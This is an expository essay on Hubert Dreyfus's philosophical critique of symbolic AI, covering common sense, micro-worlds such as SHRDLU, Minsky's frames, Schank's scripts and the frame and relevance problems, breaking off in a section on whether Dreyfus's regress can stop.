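# Hubert Dreyfus on common sense, relevance and the background as limits of symbolic AI

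## The view Dreyfus attacked and the grounds of his attack

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) was an American philosopher who argued, from 1965 until his death, that symbolic AI would not work. Symbolic AI, also called "good old-fashioned AI" (GOFAI), tries to produce intelligence by using formal rules to manipulate explicit symbols, which stand for things and facts. It dominated the field by 1970 and lost ground only in the 1980s. Dreyfus held that facts and rules are useful only to someone who already grasps what matters in a situation, and that this grasp is a skill, not more facts.

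### Symbols, rules and a million facts

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, gave symbolic AI its best-known formulation in their 1975 Turing Award lecture. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, they define a physical symbol system as consisting of symbols, which are physical patterns; expressions, which are structures of symbols; and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. Some expressions designate processes, which the system can carry out. General-purpose computers come close to fitting this description.

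Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis states that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They used "necessary" to mean that any system that shows general intelligence will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system, and "sufficient" to mean that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. They meant intelligence with the same scope as human action, which lets a system behave in any real situation in a way that suits its ends and adapts to the demands of its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity. They offered this as an empirical hypothesis that could turn out false. In its favour they cited programs that solved problems, models of human problem solving, and the absence of any specific rival account of how intelligence might come about.

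If intelligence works on symbols, a machine with common sense needs symbols for what everybody knows. In 1968 Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), guessed how much knowledge that would be, in a passage Dreyfus (1972) quotes in *What Computers Can't Do*. Minsky counted what a person knows about a few thousand objects and how to use them, some hundreds of people known fairly well, and a few dozen known in far more detail, among other things. He estimated that sensible behaviour in ordinary situations takes about a hundred thousand "elements of knowledge" and a very great intelligence takes a million, and suggested that anyone unconvinced multiply these figures by ten. He knew that organising so much material would be hard, but still expected researchers to have substantially solved the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation.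 By 1982, as Dreyfus (1992) recalls in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Minsky was telling a reporter that artificial intelligence was among the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

### How the argument developed

Dreyfus came from Terre Haute, Indiana, discovered the German philosopher Martin Heidegger as a student at Harvard, and was teaching at MIT in the mid-1960s, when Minsky's laboratory was there. He then taught at Berkeley for almost half a century. According to the University of California Academic Senate's *In Memoriam Hubert Dreyfus* (2020), his reading of Heidegger centred on the idea that practical engagement with the world comes before conceptual understanding, or knowing how before knowing that.

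The RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, issued Dreyfus's first attack, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, in December 1965. Dreyfus (1965) described a recurrent pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulty in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He traced the difficulties to three human ways of handling information that programs lack. People have a "fringe consciousness" of cues they are not attending to, while a program must search through possibilities using rules of thumb. People also distinguish the essential from the accidental, while a program proceeds by trial and error. Finally, people tolerate ambiguity, while a program must enumerate the alternatives. He concluded that tasks requiring these abilities must await "computers of an entirely different sort", for which the only existing prototype was the human brain.

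*What Computers Can't Do* followed in 1972. In it, Dreyfus newly asked why researchers stayed confident when their results were so limited, and he argued that they relied on assumptions they had never tested. A second edition in 1979 added a long introduction, and a third in 1992 added another introduction and a new title, *What Computers Still Can't Do*.

In the 1992 introduction, Dreyfus describes his critique as a "repeatedly revised attempt to justify my intuition", an intuition he owed to Heidegger, Maurice Merleau-Ponty and the later Ludwig Wittgenstein. He first argued that a person's sense of relevance is holistic and depends on being involved in some activity, whereas symbols are separate items detached from any activity. By 1979 AI researchers had met the difficulty themselves and called it the commonsense knowledge problem. Dreyfus then replied that they had misdescribed it, because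 the everyday understanding that programs lacked was a kind of know-how. It seemed hopeless to him to turn that know-how, and the interests, feelings and bodily capacities that belong to it, into an enormous system of beliefs.

Dreyfus admits that he did not yet have an argument that facts and rules could not represent a skill. He credits that argument to his brother Stuart, who described how learners start with rules and stop relying on them as they become experts. The brothers set this out in *Mind over Machine* (1986). Critics replied that they had described only how expertise feels, and that symbol processing must still produce it because nobody had proposed an alternative, which was also Newell and Simon's argument. The brothers first suggested that the brain might store something like holograms of situations, an idea Dreyfus later called vague and implausible. The revival of neural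 networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of connections, gave him a better reply, and by 1992 he was writing of symbolic AI as a past era.

In the last stage of his attack, Dreyfus (2007) turned to AI that took Heidegger as its guide, in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, published in the journal *Philosophical Psychology*. According to the essay's full title, fixing this AI would require making it more Heideggerian.

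By his own account, Dreyfus reached his conclusion first and found the arguments for it over about twenty years. This is a reason to assess each argument separately, though it doesn't count against any of them.

### Two assumptions

Two of the assumptions that Dreyfus identified in 1972 matter most to his argument. The first, which he called epistemological, is that all knowledge can be formalised, so that whatever anyone understands can be expressed as logical relations. The second, which he called ontological, is that the world consists of context-free facts, "a set of facts each logically independent of all the others". A fact is context-free if it can be identified without knowing the situation or purpose in which it figures.

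The epistemological assumption holds that all behaviour that is not arbitrary can be described by rules, and that a computer can use those rules to reproduce it. It does not require that people follow the rules, even unconsciously. A cyclist keeps upright by shifting weight, for example, but an observer could describe the result with the rule that the cyclist rides along a series of curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. This rule describes what the cyclist achieves without specifying what goes on in the cyclist's head. Dreyfus thought that the success of physics had made people accept the first claim too easily. He used an argument from Wittgenstein against the second. To apply a rule, one must recognise that the situation calls for it. If recognising this takes another rule, that rule must also be applied, and so on without end.

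People evidently do not get stuck in this regress. On Wittgenstein's account, they supply as many rules as their practical purpose requires, and at some point it is obvious what to do. Dreyfus argued that a computer has no such purpose, so the regress can end only in data that need no interpretation, meaning context-free elements. The epistemological assumption therefore depends on the ontological one.

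Dreyfus took his test case for the ontological assumption from John McCarthy, another founder of AI, who had proposed a program that would reason from formal statements about situations. McCarthy defined a situation as the complete state of affairs at an instant, and one of his formulas expressed "I am at home in situation *s*". Dreyfus objected that a person can be at home while in the backyard, and can be inside a house he owns without being at home if his furniture has not yet arrived. He also argued that owning or renting depends on institutions that no description of physical states captures.

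A defender of symbolic AI will say that gardens, furniture and leases are just more facts, and that the program needs them too. Dreyfus took this reply seriously, as his treatment of another example shows. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had imagined a story in which little John looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." No program, Bar-Hillel claimed, could work out that the pen is a playpen, because that takes knowledge of the relative sizes of things, and the facts people know are in a sense infinite in number. Dreyfus thought this claimed too much. A program can derive new facts from old ones, and if facts were all it needed, there would be no reason in principle why it should not store them and find the right ones. His own objection was that the context settles what the facts signify. Whispered in a James Bond film, the same sentence might well refer to a fountain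 pen. Unless some facts keep the same relevance and significance in every situation, and nobody had produced any, a computer would need a way of recognising situations before it could use its facts. This is a challenge and falls short of a proof. (Programs that learn from text now cope with sentences like Bar-Hillel's, though without the explicit catalogue of facts that he and Minsky had in mind.)

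Dreyfus did not deny that machines could think, and neither assumption concerns that question. In 1965 he asked only how far a digital computer could be programmed to show simple intelligent behaviour, such as playing games and reading sentences. In 1972 he wrote that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like the human one, with sense organs and a body, would no doubt be intelligent. He also granted that a digital computer could in principle simulate a nervous system by solving the equations of its physics and chemistry. Such a machine would calculate with voltages and concentrations and would contain no symbols for chairs or playpens, so its success would not vindicate symbolic AI. He doubted that anyone could build it, citing H. J. Bremermann's calculation that no system can process more than 2 × 10<sup>47</sup> bits per second for each gram of its mass. This is a poor reason for doubt,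 since the limit is extremely generous for simulating an organ that weighs less than two kilograms.

Dreyfus's rejection of symbolic AI varied in strength. In 1972 he held that the epistemological assumption, correctly understood, counted against the very possibility of AI. Twenty years later he wrote that symbolic AI's failure "does not mean that this sort of AI is impossible", because nobody had proved that it was. He claimed only that there was no reason to think it could ever succeed.

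### The background

On Dreyfus's view, a collection of facts leaves out the background, which is the unspoken understanding of things, people and practices against which particular facts make sense. He argued, for example, that recognising something as a chair means understanding how it relates to other objects and to human beings. This involves the shape of the human body, the institution of furniture and the fact that people get tired, and each of these in turn makes sense only as part of human activity. People don't run through any of this when they sit down. They can put some of it into words when asked, but Dreyfus saw no reason to conclude that the words were already there, unconsciously, before the question, or that anyone could put all of it into words.

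The idea came from a dispute within philosophy. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology (the study of how things present themselves in experience), held that the mind refers to an object by way of a meaning, which contains rules for which features of the object to expect as certain and which as merely possible. Dreyfus and Dreyfus point out in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* that Minsky's frames, data structures for typical situations, have much the same design. Husserl thought the background was a very complicated system of beliefs that a thinker who stood back from everyday life could in principle write out. He tried for twenty-five years to spell out what goes into the representation of everyday objects, but kept having to include more of what people ordinarily understand about the world, and at seventy-five he called phenomenology an "infinite task".

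Heidegger, whose mentor was Husserl, denied that there was a system of beliefs to write out. A carpenter who uses a hammer exercises a skill, amid other equipment, purposes and social roles, without needing to represent the skill in the mind or the surroundings as a set of facts. Wittgenstein reached a similar view by giving up his own earlier one. In the *Tractatus* he had defined the world as the totality of facts and supposed that analysis would end in simple objects. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) he wrote that it makes no sense to speak absolutely of the "simple parts of a chair". A carpenter might count legs and a seat, and a chemist cellulose and glue, because what counts as a part depends on why one is dividing the chair. Dreyfus and Dreyfus conclude that anyone in AI who looks for elements free of all purpose is removing the organisation that makes them usable.

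These precedents do not settle the matter, because Husserl's failure to finish does not prove that the task is endless, and he had no machine to store or test his results. But for a long time AI researchers did not argue the point. Newell conceded, in a history of the field that Dreyfus and Dreyfus quote, that the published replies to Dreyfus "have simply not engaged this issue".

### Three problems under one name

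When researchers tried to write common sense down, they ran into what they called the commonsense knowledge problem. Dreyfus found at least three problems under that name. Suppose a program has to advise a host whose guest arrives to find every chair taken. First, its knowledge of chairs, guests and manners must be organised so that it can draw inferences from it. Second, it must find the relevant facts, such as that a piano stool will do as a seat, without searching through everything else it has stored about pianos. Third, a good host knows how to offer a seat without embarrassing anyone. This is know-how, an ability, but the program can have it only as knowing-that, as statements that are true or false, and it is unclear how, or whether, anyone could write such statements.

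Dreyfus wrote that none of the three problems had a generally accepted solution and that no one had proved them insoluble. He added that people face the task of putting common sense into formal rules and features only if they already assume that it comes from a vast database of statements.

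## Micro-worlds, frames and scripts

When *What Computers Can't Do* appeared in 1972, reviewers within AI complained that Dreyfus had ignored the best recent programs. Their favourite example was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970. A person typed English sentences about toy blocks on a table, and the program moved the blocks and answered questions about them. Dreyfus replied in the introduction to the book's 1979 edition, where he also discussed frames and scripts, two newer ways of storing common sense.

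### How SHRDLU worked

SHRDLU's table, box, blocks and pyramids existed only as data and as a picture on a screen. Minsky and Papert (1972) explain in *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* that a database recorded each object's type, colour, size and position, and what it rested on. Winograd kept the physics simple. Objects never rotated, and each one rested on whatever lay directly below its centre of gravity, so the program could not recognise that a simple bridge had support. A simulated hand could only move, grasp and let go.

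Much of the program's knowledge was stored as procedures. The procedure for grasping a block checked that the hand could lift it. If the hand was full, it called another procedure to put the load down, and if something stood on the block, it called one to clear the top, which required finding or making an empty space elsewhere. When a step failed, the program returned to its last choice and tried an alternative. It planned the whole sequence before the hand moved. It also recorded its larger goals and the goal each one served, so it could answer a string of "why" questions. When the user asked why it had cleared off a red cube, it answered that it had done so to put the cube on a green one. Further questions led to the goal of building a stack and finally to "because you asked me to".

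The grammar also consisted of procedures, and the parser could consult the rest of the system while it worked. Given "pick up a big red block", it read the opening verb as a sign of a command and then looked for an object. It turned a phrase such as "a red cube" into a search for a block that has equal sides and is red. These searches helped with ambiguity. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" could refer to a pyramid already on a block, or it could name the block as the destination. Only the second reading made sense in the scene, so the program chose it.

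A user typed "the blue pyramid is mine", and SHRDLU printed "I understand" and stored the statement. The user then claimed to own blocks that were not red, but nothing that supported a pyramid, and the program created two theorems, or rules of inference, about "owning". It used these to deduce that the user did not own the box, which had a pyramid in it, but did own the blue block and the blue pyramid inside.

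SHRDLU could do little else with the word "own". When the user said that there had been five blocks to the left of the box, the program checked its records and replied that there had been only four. But it accepted statements about owning without checking them, because nothing in its model of the blocks could show whether they were true. Minsky and Papert call owning a "token" example with no connection to the rest of the micro-world. They also advise reading the dialogue "with some skepticism", since it works only because the user stays within the program's limits.

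Dreyfus quotes a similar criticism from Herbert Simon, who did not oppose symbolic AI. Simon observed that SHRDLU checked whether something was owned only by looking for the tag "owned". A program that understood owning might recall how it had acquired a box or look for the receipt, and would respond differently if asked to move someone else's box. Dreyfus adds that SHRDLU would also have to understand that it could not own anything, since it belonged to no community in which owning makes sense. A programmer could supply that as one more fact, but Simon's tests are more demanding because they involve buying, remembering and the law, which have nothing to do with blocks.

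The philosopher John Haugeland made the point in 1985 by imagining that someone offers SHRDLU a deal, "Trade you a squirtgun for a big red block," quoted in the blog post *John Haugeland on the failure of micro-worlds* (The Universe of Discourse, 2026). SHRDLU's vocabulary does not include "trade". The program can learn new words from definitions, as it did when Winograd defined a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid. But in Haugeland's exchange, the definition of "trade" uses "free", that of "free" uses "act", and that of "act" uses "people", and the program lacks all of these words too. Haugeland wanted a reply that haggled, for example by saying that SHRDLU already had a squirtgun but would give two blocks and a pyramid for a frog. To produce that reply, a program must take into account that a second squirtgun is worth less than the first.

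The blog's author then set up a pretend blocks world with Claude, Anthropic's language model, and made it the same offer. Claude replied that it had no way to accept a squirtgun but could simply add a big red block. One conversation is weak evidence, but The Universe of Discourse is surely right that this reply would have satisfied Haugeland. It does not show that building outwards from SHRDLU would have worked, since Claude learned from text and was not given a hand-written theory of trading.

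### The case for micro-worlds

Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert knew that SHRDLU's surroundings were artificial. They called such a domain a micro-world, a small model in which the programmer has fixed in advance everything that could be relevant. They defended the method by describing an engineer who analyses a physical system, at first pretending that all its parts are perfectly rigid and that there is no friction. The equations then give an absurd answer, infinite resistance at a certain frequency. An experienced engineer recognises this as a sign that the real system has a resonance near that frequency, and builds a second model, with damping, that is reliable only in that range. The engineer may then build a third. Each model describes a "fairyland", and almost every statement about it would be false of the real world, yet engineers could not work without such models.

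They therefore planned to build a collection of micro-worlds and "ultimately to learn how to knit them together". They didn't expect this to be quick. They wrote that the common sense needed to change a tyre or get to the airport could fill a small book, and that they had no right to expect new problems to become easy until a program had the breadth of knowledge a child gains in elementary school.

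Dreyfus thought that Minsky and Papert's own examples counted against the plan. Their 1970 memo discussed a fable in which a fox flatters a crow into singing, so that it drops its meat. A child who understands the story can say whether the fox really thought the crow had a lovely voice. Minsky and Papert saw that simpler grammar or more powerful logic would not help a program to answer. It lacked a "micro-theory" of flattery, which would cover when to expect flattery, what forms it takes and what comes of it. But they added that one could hardly explain flattery to a program with no prior knowledge that people make statements for reasons other than giving information, and that the task would be almost impossible if the program had no concept of purpose. Dreyfus was surprised that they could write this and still suppose that flattery had a self-contained theory.

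Their other example was a child's bargain. Janet tells another child that his ball isn't very good and offers her lollipop for it. Minsky and Papert listed what a listener must know about to understand this, including owning, persuading, pretending, anger and its causes, and how the value of food compares with the value of toys. They admitted that the list seemed endless at first, but believed it was "only large" and that new concepts would eventually become harder to find and less necessary. Dreyfus called this belief "totally unjustified". Minsky and Papert had presented it as a conjecture, however, and they had barely started the list, so it could not show either that it would end or that it would go on for ever.

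### A universe and a world

Dreyfus had a further reason for doubting that micro-worlds could be combined into the everyday world, and Dreyfus and Dreyfus state it most clearly. Following Heidegger, they distinguish a universe from a world. A universe is a set of interrelated facts, like the physical universe. A world is an organised body of objects, purposes, skills and practices that gives human activities their meaning. The physical universe has no meaning in this sense, but the worlds of physics, business and the theatre do.

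Each of these worlds is a local elaboration of the shared everyday world. Someone who joins a theatre company already knows what it means to pretend, make a promise or be late, and learns the ways of the theatre on top of that. A programmer therefore cannot build everyday understanding partly out of a theory of the theatre, because that theory presupposes everyday understanding. SHRDLU's blocks do not form even a small world. Dreyfus wrote that children have a world in which blocks figure, but "there is no such thing as a blocks world". The program has a small universe, and joining it to other small universes would produce a larger universe, not a world.

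Minsky and Papert could answer that physics also began with simplified systems. Dreyfus accepted this, but argued that the approach works in physics because simple and complex physical systems presumably consist of the same basic elements and obey the same laws, so what physicists learn from simple systems carries over to complex ones. He saw no reason to think that everyday life has such elements.

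Work on line drawings shows how far the method could go when such elements do exist. Adolfo Guzman's program used eight kinds of corner to work out which regions in a drawing of overlapping blocks belonged to the same solid. David Waltz added three more kinds and could then distinguish shadows and cracks from the edges of objects. Dreyfus acknowledged that this was a real generalisation. It succeeded because geometry and optics restrict how lines can meet. But the techniques depended on straight lines, so they did not work on curved objects.

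The engineer's story has another weakness as a defence of micro-worlds, because nothing in the frictionless model indicates that an infinite resistance is really a resonance, or that a different model is needed. The engineer knows these things from experience. Minsky and Papert recognised this, and called the use of such knowledge a central problem for AI. Their analogy therefore describes an ability that a collection of micro-worlds would need, but gives no reason to expect the collection to have it.

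In 1973 Minsky and Papert reported that several people had tried to extend SHRDLU without getting very far, and blamed the complexity of the original program. Two years later, the MIT laboratory conceded in a proposal that extending such abilities to larger worlds "has not proved straightforward". Dreyfus's account would explain these failures, but they could also have happened because the program was too intricate for anyone else to modify. Dreyfus distinguishes a world from a universe by the purposes and practices that a world includes, but perhaps a programmer could describe those as well. Frames and scripts were attempts to do this.

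### Frames and the birthday present

Minsky introduced frames in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, defining a frame as "a data-structure for representing a stereotyped situation", such as being in a living room or going to a child's birthday party. Its top levels are fixed and hold what is always true of the situation. Its lower levels have slots for details of the particular case, and each slot can set conditions on what may fill it, such as being a person. The slots normally come with default values, which stand until better information replaces them. A frame also includes information about what to expect next and what to do if those expectations aren't met.

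Goldstein and Papert show the use of this in *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge* with a story by Eugene Charniak, one of Minsky's students. It is Jack's birthday, and Penny and Janet go to the store to get presents. Janet decides on a top. Penny tells her not to buy it, because Jack has a top and "will make you take it back". A rule that matched "it" to the last top mentioned would pick the one Jack already has, but readers know Penny means the new one. To know this, they must supply facts the story leaves out: that the presents are for Jack, that Janet intends the top as a present, and that someone who has a top does not want another.

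Charniak's program, which he wrote before Minsky proposed frames, worked similarly. When a story mentioned a birthday, the program activated procedures called demons, which ran if likely developments occurred and added unstated facts to the program's record of the story. One demon covered the possibility that the recipient would not want a present and would ask the giver to return it. When the story reached that point, the program could identify "it" as the new top.

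Goldstein and Papert grant that storing a few general rules, such as that shops exchange unused goods, and letting the program deduce the rest would save memory and make the knowledge easier to update. But the program would have to detect that it needed a rule, then pick the right ones from a very large stock. A birthday frame, by contrast, already contains the usual difficulties with presents, including the chance that the recipient already has the same thing. Goldstein and Papert's "fundamental frame assumption" was that fewer situations are really new than people think, so programmers can analyse most situations in advance.

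Dreyfus concentrated on the idea that someone who has a top does not want another, which generalizes to the rule that nobody wants two of the same thing. In *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, a lecture that retells the story with a kite, Dreyfus (1998) asks which frame this rule belongs in, since it does not seem to be about birthday parties, household objects or gifts. The rule is also false, because people are glad to have more money, marbles and cookies. But these exceptions have exceptions, since one cookie is enough if it is three feet across, and a thousand marbles are more than most children can handle. Those have exceptions too, since a cookie monster would want a second giant cookie and a marble fanatic would want the thousand marbles.

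Defaults were supposed to cope with exceptions. Goldstein and Papert say that where a default does not fit, "the text must supply the exceptions". Dreyfus answered that it usually won't. If Janet bought marbles for a boy who already had some, no author would stop to explain that marbles are different, because readers know it. This defeats the reply as Goldstein and Papert gave it. They could have said instead that the program should store the exceptions itself, with a note under "marbles" that overrides the general rule. Dreyfus objected that such notes would never be complete, because each would describe what is normally so and would need further notes for abnormal cases.

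That argument shows less than Dreyfus wanted. A program could follow most children's stories without a note about giant cookies, and people don't foresee every exception either. But a longer list of notes makes it harder to determine which one applies, and Minsky gave little detail on how a program would do this. He expected problems with toy chairs and with ornamental chairs too delicate to sit on, and suggested that a program should set aside its usual tests for a chair and respond to "contexts involving art or play". Dreyfus agreed that the program had to do this, but asked what features it would use to recognise art or play.

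### Scripts and the restaurant

Roger Schank, at Yale, applied a similar idea to sequences of events. A script, in his and Robert Abelson's sense, describes the normal course of a familiar activity. The restaurant script has four roles (customer, waitress, chef and cashier) and four scenes in a fixed order: entering, ordering, eating and leaving. Schank built the steps of each scene from eleven primitive acts. The customer's walk to the table is a PTRANS, a change in the physical location of an object. Eating is an INGEST, and leaving a tip is an ATRANS, a transfer of something abstract such as possession. If a story doesn't specify who John's tip was for, a program with this script can fill in that it was for the waitress.

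Dreyfus doubted that even the primitive acts were free of context. The seemingly factual question of whether a thing has changed its location, and so whether a PTRANS has occurred, can depend on why one is asking. An example is a passenger who stands still in a lift going from one deck of a moving ocean liner to another.

Dreyfus then raised questions that the restaurant script doesn't cover, such as whether the waitress was dressed when she took the order, whether she walked forwards or backwards, and whether the customer ate with his mouth or his ear. Any diner could answer them. If a program has to reply that it doesn't know, Dreyfus argued, then its correct answers were tricks or lucky guesses and it has understood nothing about restaurants.

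Adding the missing facts would still leave situations that the script doesn't cover. Somebody could enter in a few minutes that waitresses wear clothes and that people eat with their mouths, and store these facts where every script can use them. Dreyfus knew that Schank would also extend the script to cover cases such as a dish that has run out or a mistake in the bill. But the jukebox might be too loud, there might be flies on the counter, or the customer's girlfriend might order pastrami on white bread with mayonnaise, as in the film *Annie Hall*. Dreyfus argued that diners cope with such things because going to a restaurant is part of a much wider activity of entering buildings, getting what one wants and dealing with people.

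Schank also had a general rule for surprises. Stories usually mention anything out of the ordinary, so a program can look for it. Dreyfus objected that the story's author has then done the essential work of deciding which events matter. This is a good objection to the claim that the program understands restaurants, but a weaker one to the claim that it understands stories, since human readers also rely on authors to tell them what matters.

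Stories raise a difficulty of their own because a script fixes in advance which actions are important, while in a story an action's importance depends on the story itself. Dreyfus illustrated this with Schank's script for a bus trip, in which the passenger thanks the driver. In a story about a long journey, thanking the driver would be too trivial to include in a summary, but if the passenger is a misanthrope who has never thanked anyone before, it might be the whole point.

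Dreyfus's questions prove that the restaurant script leaves out most of what diners know, but the missing part could still consist of facts, because each question has an answer that somebody can write down. Whether a programmer could ever add enough facts was a testable question, and Douglas Lenat's Cyc project later tried to answer it. Schank hoped for a program that would learn as a child does instead of being "spoon-fed", though he thought this might have to wait for machines that could see and handle things. Dreyfus noticed that robot builders, in turn, were waiting for a better way to represent knowledge.

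### Winograd's change of mind

Winograd was cautious about SHRDLU from early on. In *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, given in Tokyo, Winograd (1974) said that programs of its generation handled more of language than earlier ones because they kept to "a very narrow domain". He also warned that people read their own ideas of what a program understands into its replies. His example was ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychiatrist and answered any sentence containing the word "mother" by asking to hear more about the user's family. Later in the 1970s he called the programs of SHRDLU's period "much too literal". He wrote that they built meanings out of words as if from bricks, whereas real speech offers hints and sketches that a listener has to complete.

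Terry Winograd and Daniel Bobrow began work on KRL, a language for representing knowledge that relied more on typical cases than on strict definitions. Winograd explained the idea with the example of a host who wants to invite some bachelors to a party. A man who has lived happily for five years with the mother of his child, without marrying her, fits the dictionary definition of a bachelor but is not the kind of guest the host has in mind. A man who married a friend only to escape the draft, and who goes out with other women, does not fit the definition but might be a welcome guest. On Winograd's account, people understand the word by thinking of a typical bachelor, and how well someone matches depends on the context. Dreyfus thought the future of AI depended on work of this kind, but he found no explanation in it of how a program would determine the context.

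By 1988, according to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, Winograd had "lost faith" in AI and was teaching Heidegger in his computer science course at Stanford. He identified the obstacle as "the difficulty of formalizing the commonsense background" that determines which scripts, goals and strategies are relevant and how they interact. His opinion carries some weight because he had written the program that AI researchers cited against Dreyfus and had then spent years trying to overcome its limits. He did not say that formalizing the background was impossible. But if he was right about the obstacle, writing more scripts would not remove it, because a program would still need a way to choose among them.

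## Relevance and the frame problem

Philosophers now use the term "frame problem" for the difficulty of choosing among scripts and, more generally, among stored facts. The term is unrelated to Minsky's frames. It originally referred to a much narrower difficulty in describing actions in logic, which logicians have largely solved.

### What an action leaves unchanged

*Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) describes a program that would decide what to do by inferring, in a formal language, that a certain strategy would achieve its goal. Such a program has to work out what the world will be like after each step. Suppose a red robot moves from room A to room B. From a statement of what moving does, the program can infer that the robot is now in B. It cannot infer that the robot is still red, because it is logically possible that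 moving changes a robot's colour. The programmer has to add a statement that it doesn't, which logicians call a frame axiom. McCarthy's workshop notes, *The Frame Problem Today* (1987), define the frame problem as how to write rules for the effects of actions without having to state everything that doesn't change.

The number of frame axioms grows quickly with the size of the domain. In a small domain with 20 actions and 50 facts that can change, where each action changes 2 facts, the programmer needs 20 × 2 = 40 statements of what changes. But there are 20 × 50 = 1,000 pairs of an action and a fact, and each of the remaining 960 pairs needs a frame axiom to state that the action leaves the fact unchanged. Adding one more fact, such as whether a door is locked, may require up to 20 more statements.

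One remedy is default reasoning, in which a program draws conclusions provisionally and withdraws any that conflict with other information. A single rule, that facts persist unless something changes them, can then replace all 960 axioms. But this rule can also allow unintended outcomes. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott considered a story in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a victim. The victim should die, but the rule also allows a version in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the victim lives, because this version involves no more exceptions to persistence than the intended one.

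In 1991 Raymond Reiter found a solution that uses ordinary logic. For each fact, the programmer writes one axiom that covers everything that can make it true or false. For example, the robot is red after an action if and only if the action was painting it red, or it was already red and the action was not painting it another colour. Fifty facts then need about fifty axioms, plus some supporting axioms. Reiter's title called this a simple solution "(sometimes)", because it works only where the programmer can list all the causes of each change.

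McCarthy pointed to progress of this kind when he reviewed *What Computers Still Can't Do* in 1996. Dreyfus had called symbolic AI a degenerating research programme, and McCarthy replied that Dreyfus had not followed the work on default reasoning, which had advanced the logical approach. His reply is fair for the narrow problem, but Reiter's axioms specify only which facts still hold after an action, not which of them a program should consider.

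The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the difference in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) with three imaginary robots. The first learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon. The robot knows this, but it pulls the wagon out without working out that the bomb will come too. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the consequences of its actions. When the bomb explodes, this robot has just finished proving that removing the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The designers order a third robot to disregard irrelevant consequences. It sits outside the room, identifying and disregarding thousands of them one by one, until the bomb explodes. Reiter's axioms would let the second robot prove very quickly that the walls keep their colour, but its mistake was to consider the walls at all.

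This wider difficulty is the relevance problem. Wheeler's *Cognition in Context* (2008) defines it as the problem of explaining how "non-magical systems", including people, think and act in ways sensitive to what is relevant in a context. Dennett thought the problem was real and unsolved, but he did not conclude that intelligence could do without stored information.

### The racing bet

Dreyfus described the relevance problem before McCarthy and Hayes named the narrow frame problem. His 1965 example was a bet on a horse race. A bettor can usually consider only the horse's age, the jockey, past performance and the competition. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just had a fight with the owner, and either could decide the race.

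A programmer could add facts about allergies and about how people behave after quarrels, and label those that matter for betting on horse races. The philosopher Charles Taylor, whom Dreyfus quoted in 1972, gave the counterexample of a jockey whose mother died yesterday. People often perform worse after a bereavement, but this affects so many activities that nobody would think to label it as relevant to horse racing. If the program instead retrieves everything connected with jockeys, men and horses, it will retrieve irrelevant facts, such as those about centaurs. Dreyfus concluded that a program will never finish if it examines every possibly relevant fact, but if it excludes some in advance, it will sometimes miss what an intelligent person would notice.

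Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, answered that people miss things too, and that anyone who is not "superhumanly quick-witted, well-informed and objective" will sometimes do worse than somebody else. He accused Dreyfus of using two standards, proving that machines could not have superhuman intelligence and then criticising AI as if he had proved that they could not have ordinary intelligence. He also objected that Dreyfus imagined computers searching their memories item by item, as though one had to read a whole telephone directory to find a number.

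The charge about two standards is a good objection to the conclusion that a machine would sometimes fail, but Dreyfus also made a more modest claim in 1972. He granted that human bettors don't know everything, and said only that they can recognise the relevance of an odd fact when they come across it. An ordinary newspaper reader who learns that the jockey's mother has died can see that this might affect the race. Language models now make such connections easily, without anyone having labelled the facts. The telephone directory is a weaker reply. A directory works because its compilers knew that people would look up numbers by name, and Papert himself observed that someone with only the number would have to read through it. Taylor's point was that nobody knows in advance which questions a fact about bereavement will help to answer.

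### Two regresses

Frames were meant to deal with this by storing together the facts that normally matter in a situation. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus objects that a system of frames "isn't in a situation" and must first identify which one it faces. He argues that a program can use a frame to select the relevant facts only once it has recognised the situation. To recognise the situation, the program must select the relevant features from the many present. It therefore needs another frame to select those features, and a further frame to determine when to use that one.

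Wheeler quotes an example of this from Dreyfus's 1992 book. To identify two dots in a picture as eyes, a program must already have recognised a face. To recognise the face, it must separate shape and hair from shadows and highlights, which it can do only if it expects faces, as it would in a domestic scene. But it must also recognise that the scene is domestic, and so attend to the people in it rather than the clouds.

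The regress of rules that Dreyfus took from Wittgenstein has the same form, with rules in place of frames. *Dreyfus Class Presentation* (1998), a university handout, gives the example of a rule for recognising plants that mentions leaves, bark and green. It adds that if people can recognise these, or something simpler, without a rule, perhaps they can recognise plants without one too.

Wheeler attributes the problem to context-free elements. If a stored item has no built-in connection to a context, something else must determine when it applies. A rule of thumb added for this purpose is also context-free, so it needs another rule of thumb, and so on indefinitely.

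### Can the regress stop?

In 1965 Dreyfus described the difficulty as a circle. The meaning of each word in a sentence depends on the context, which depends in turn on the meanings of the words, so a program would have to settle every word before it could settle any. Papert replied that by the same reasoning nobody could solve the equations *x* + *y* = 101 and *x* − *y* = 99, since one needs *y* to find *x* and *x* to find *y*. Taken together, though, they give *x* = 100 and *y* = 1. Guzman's program for analysing drawings of blocks worked in a similar way, by interpreting together corners that were ambiguous alone.

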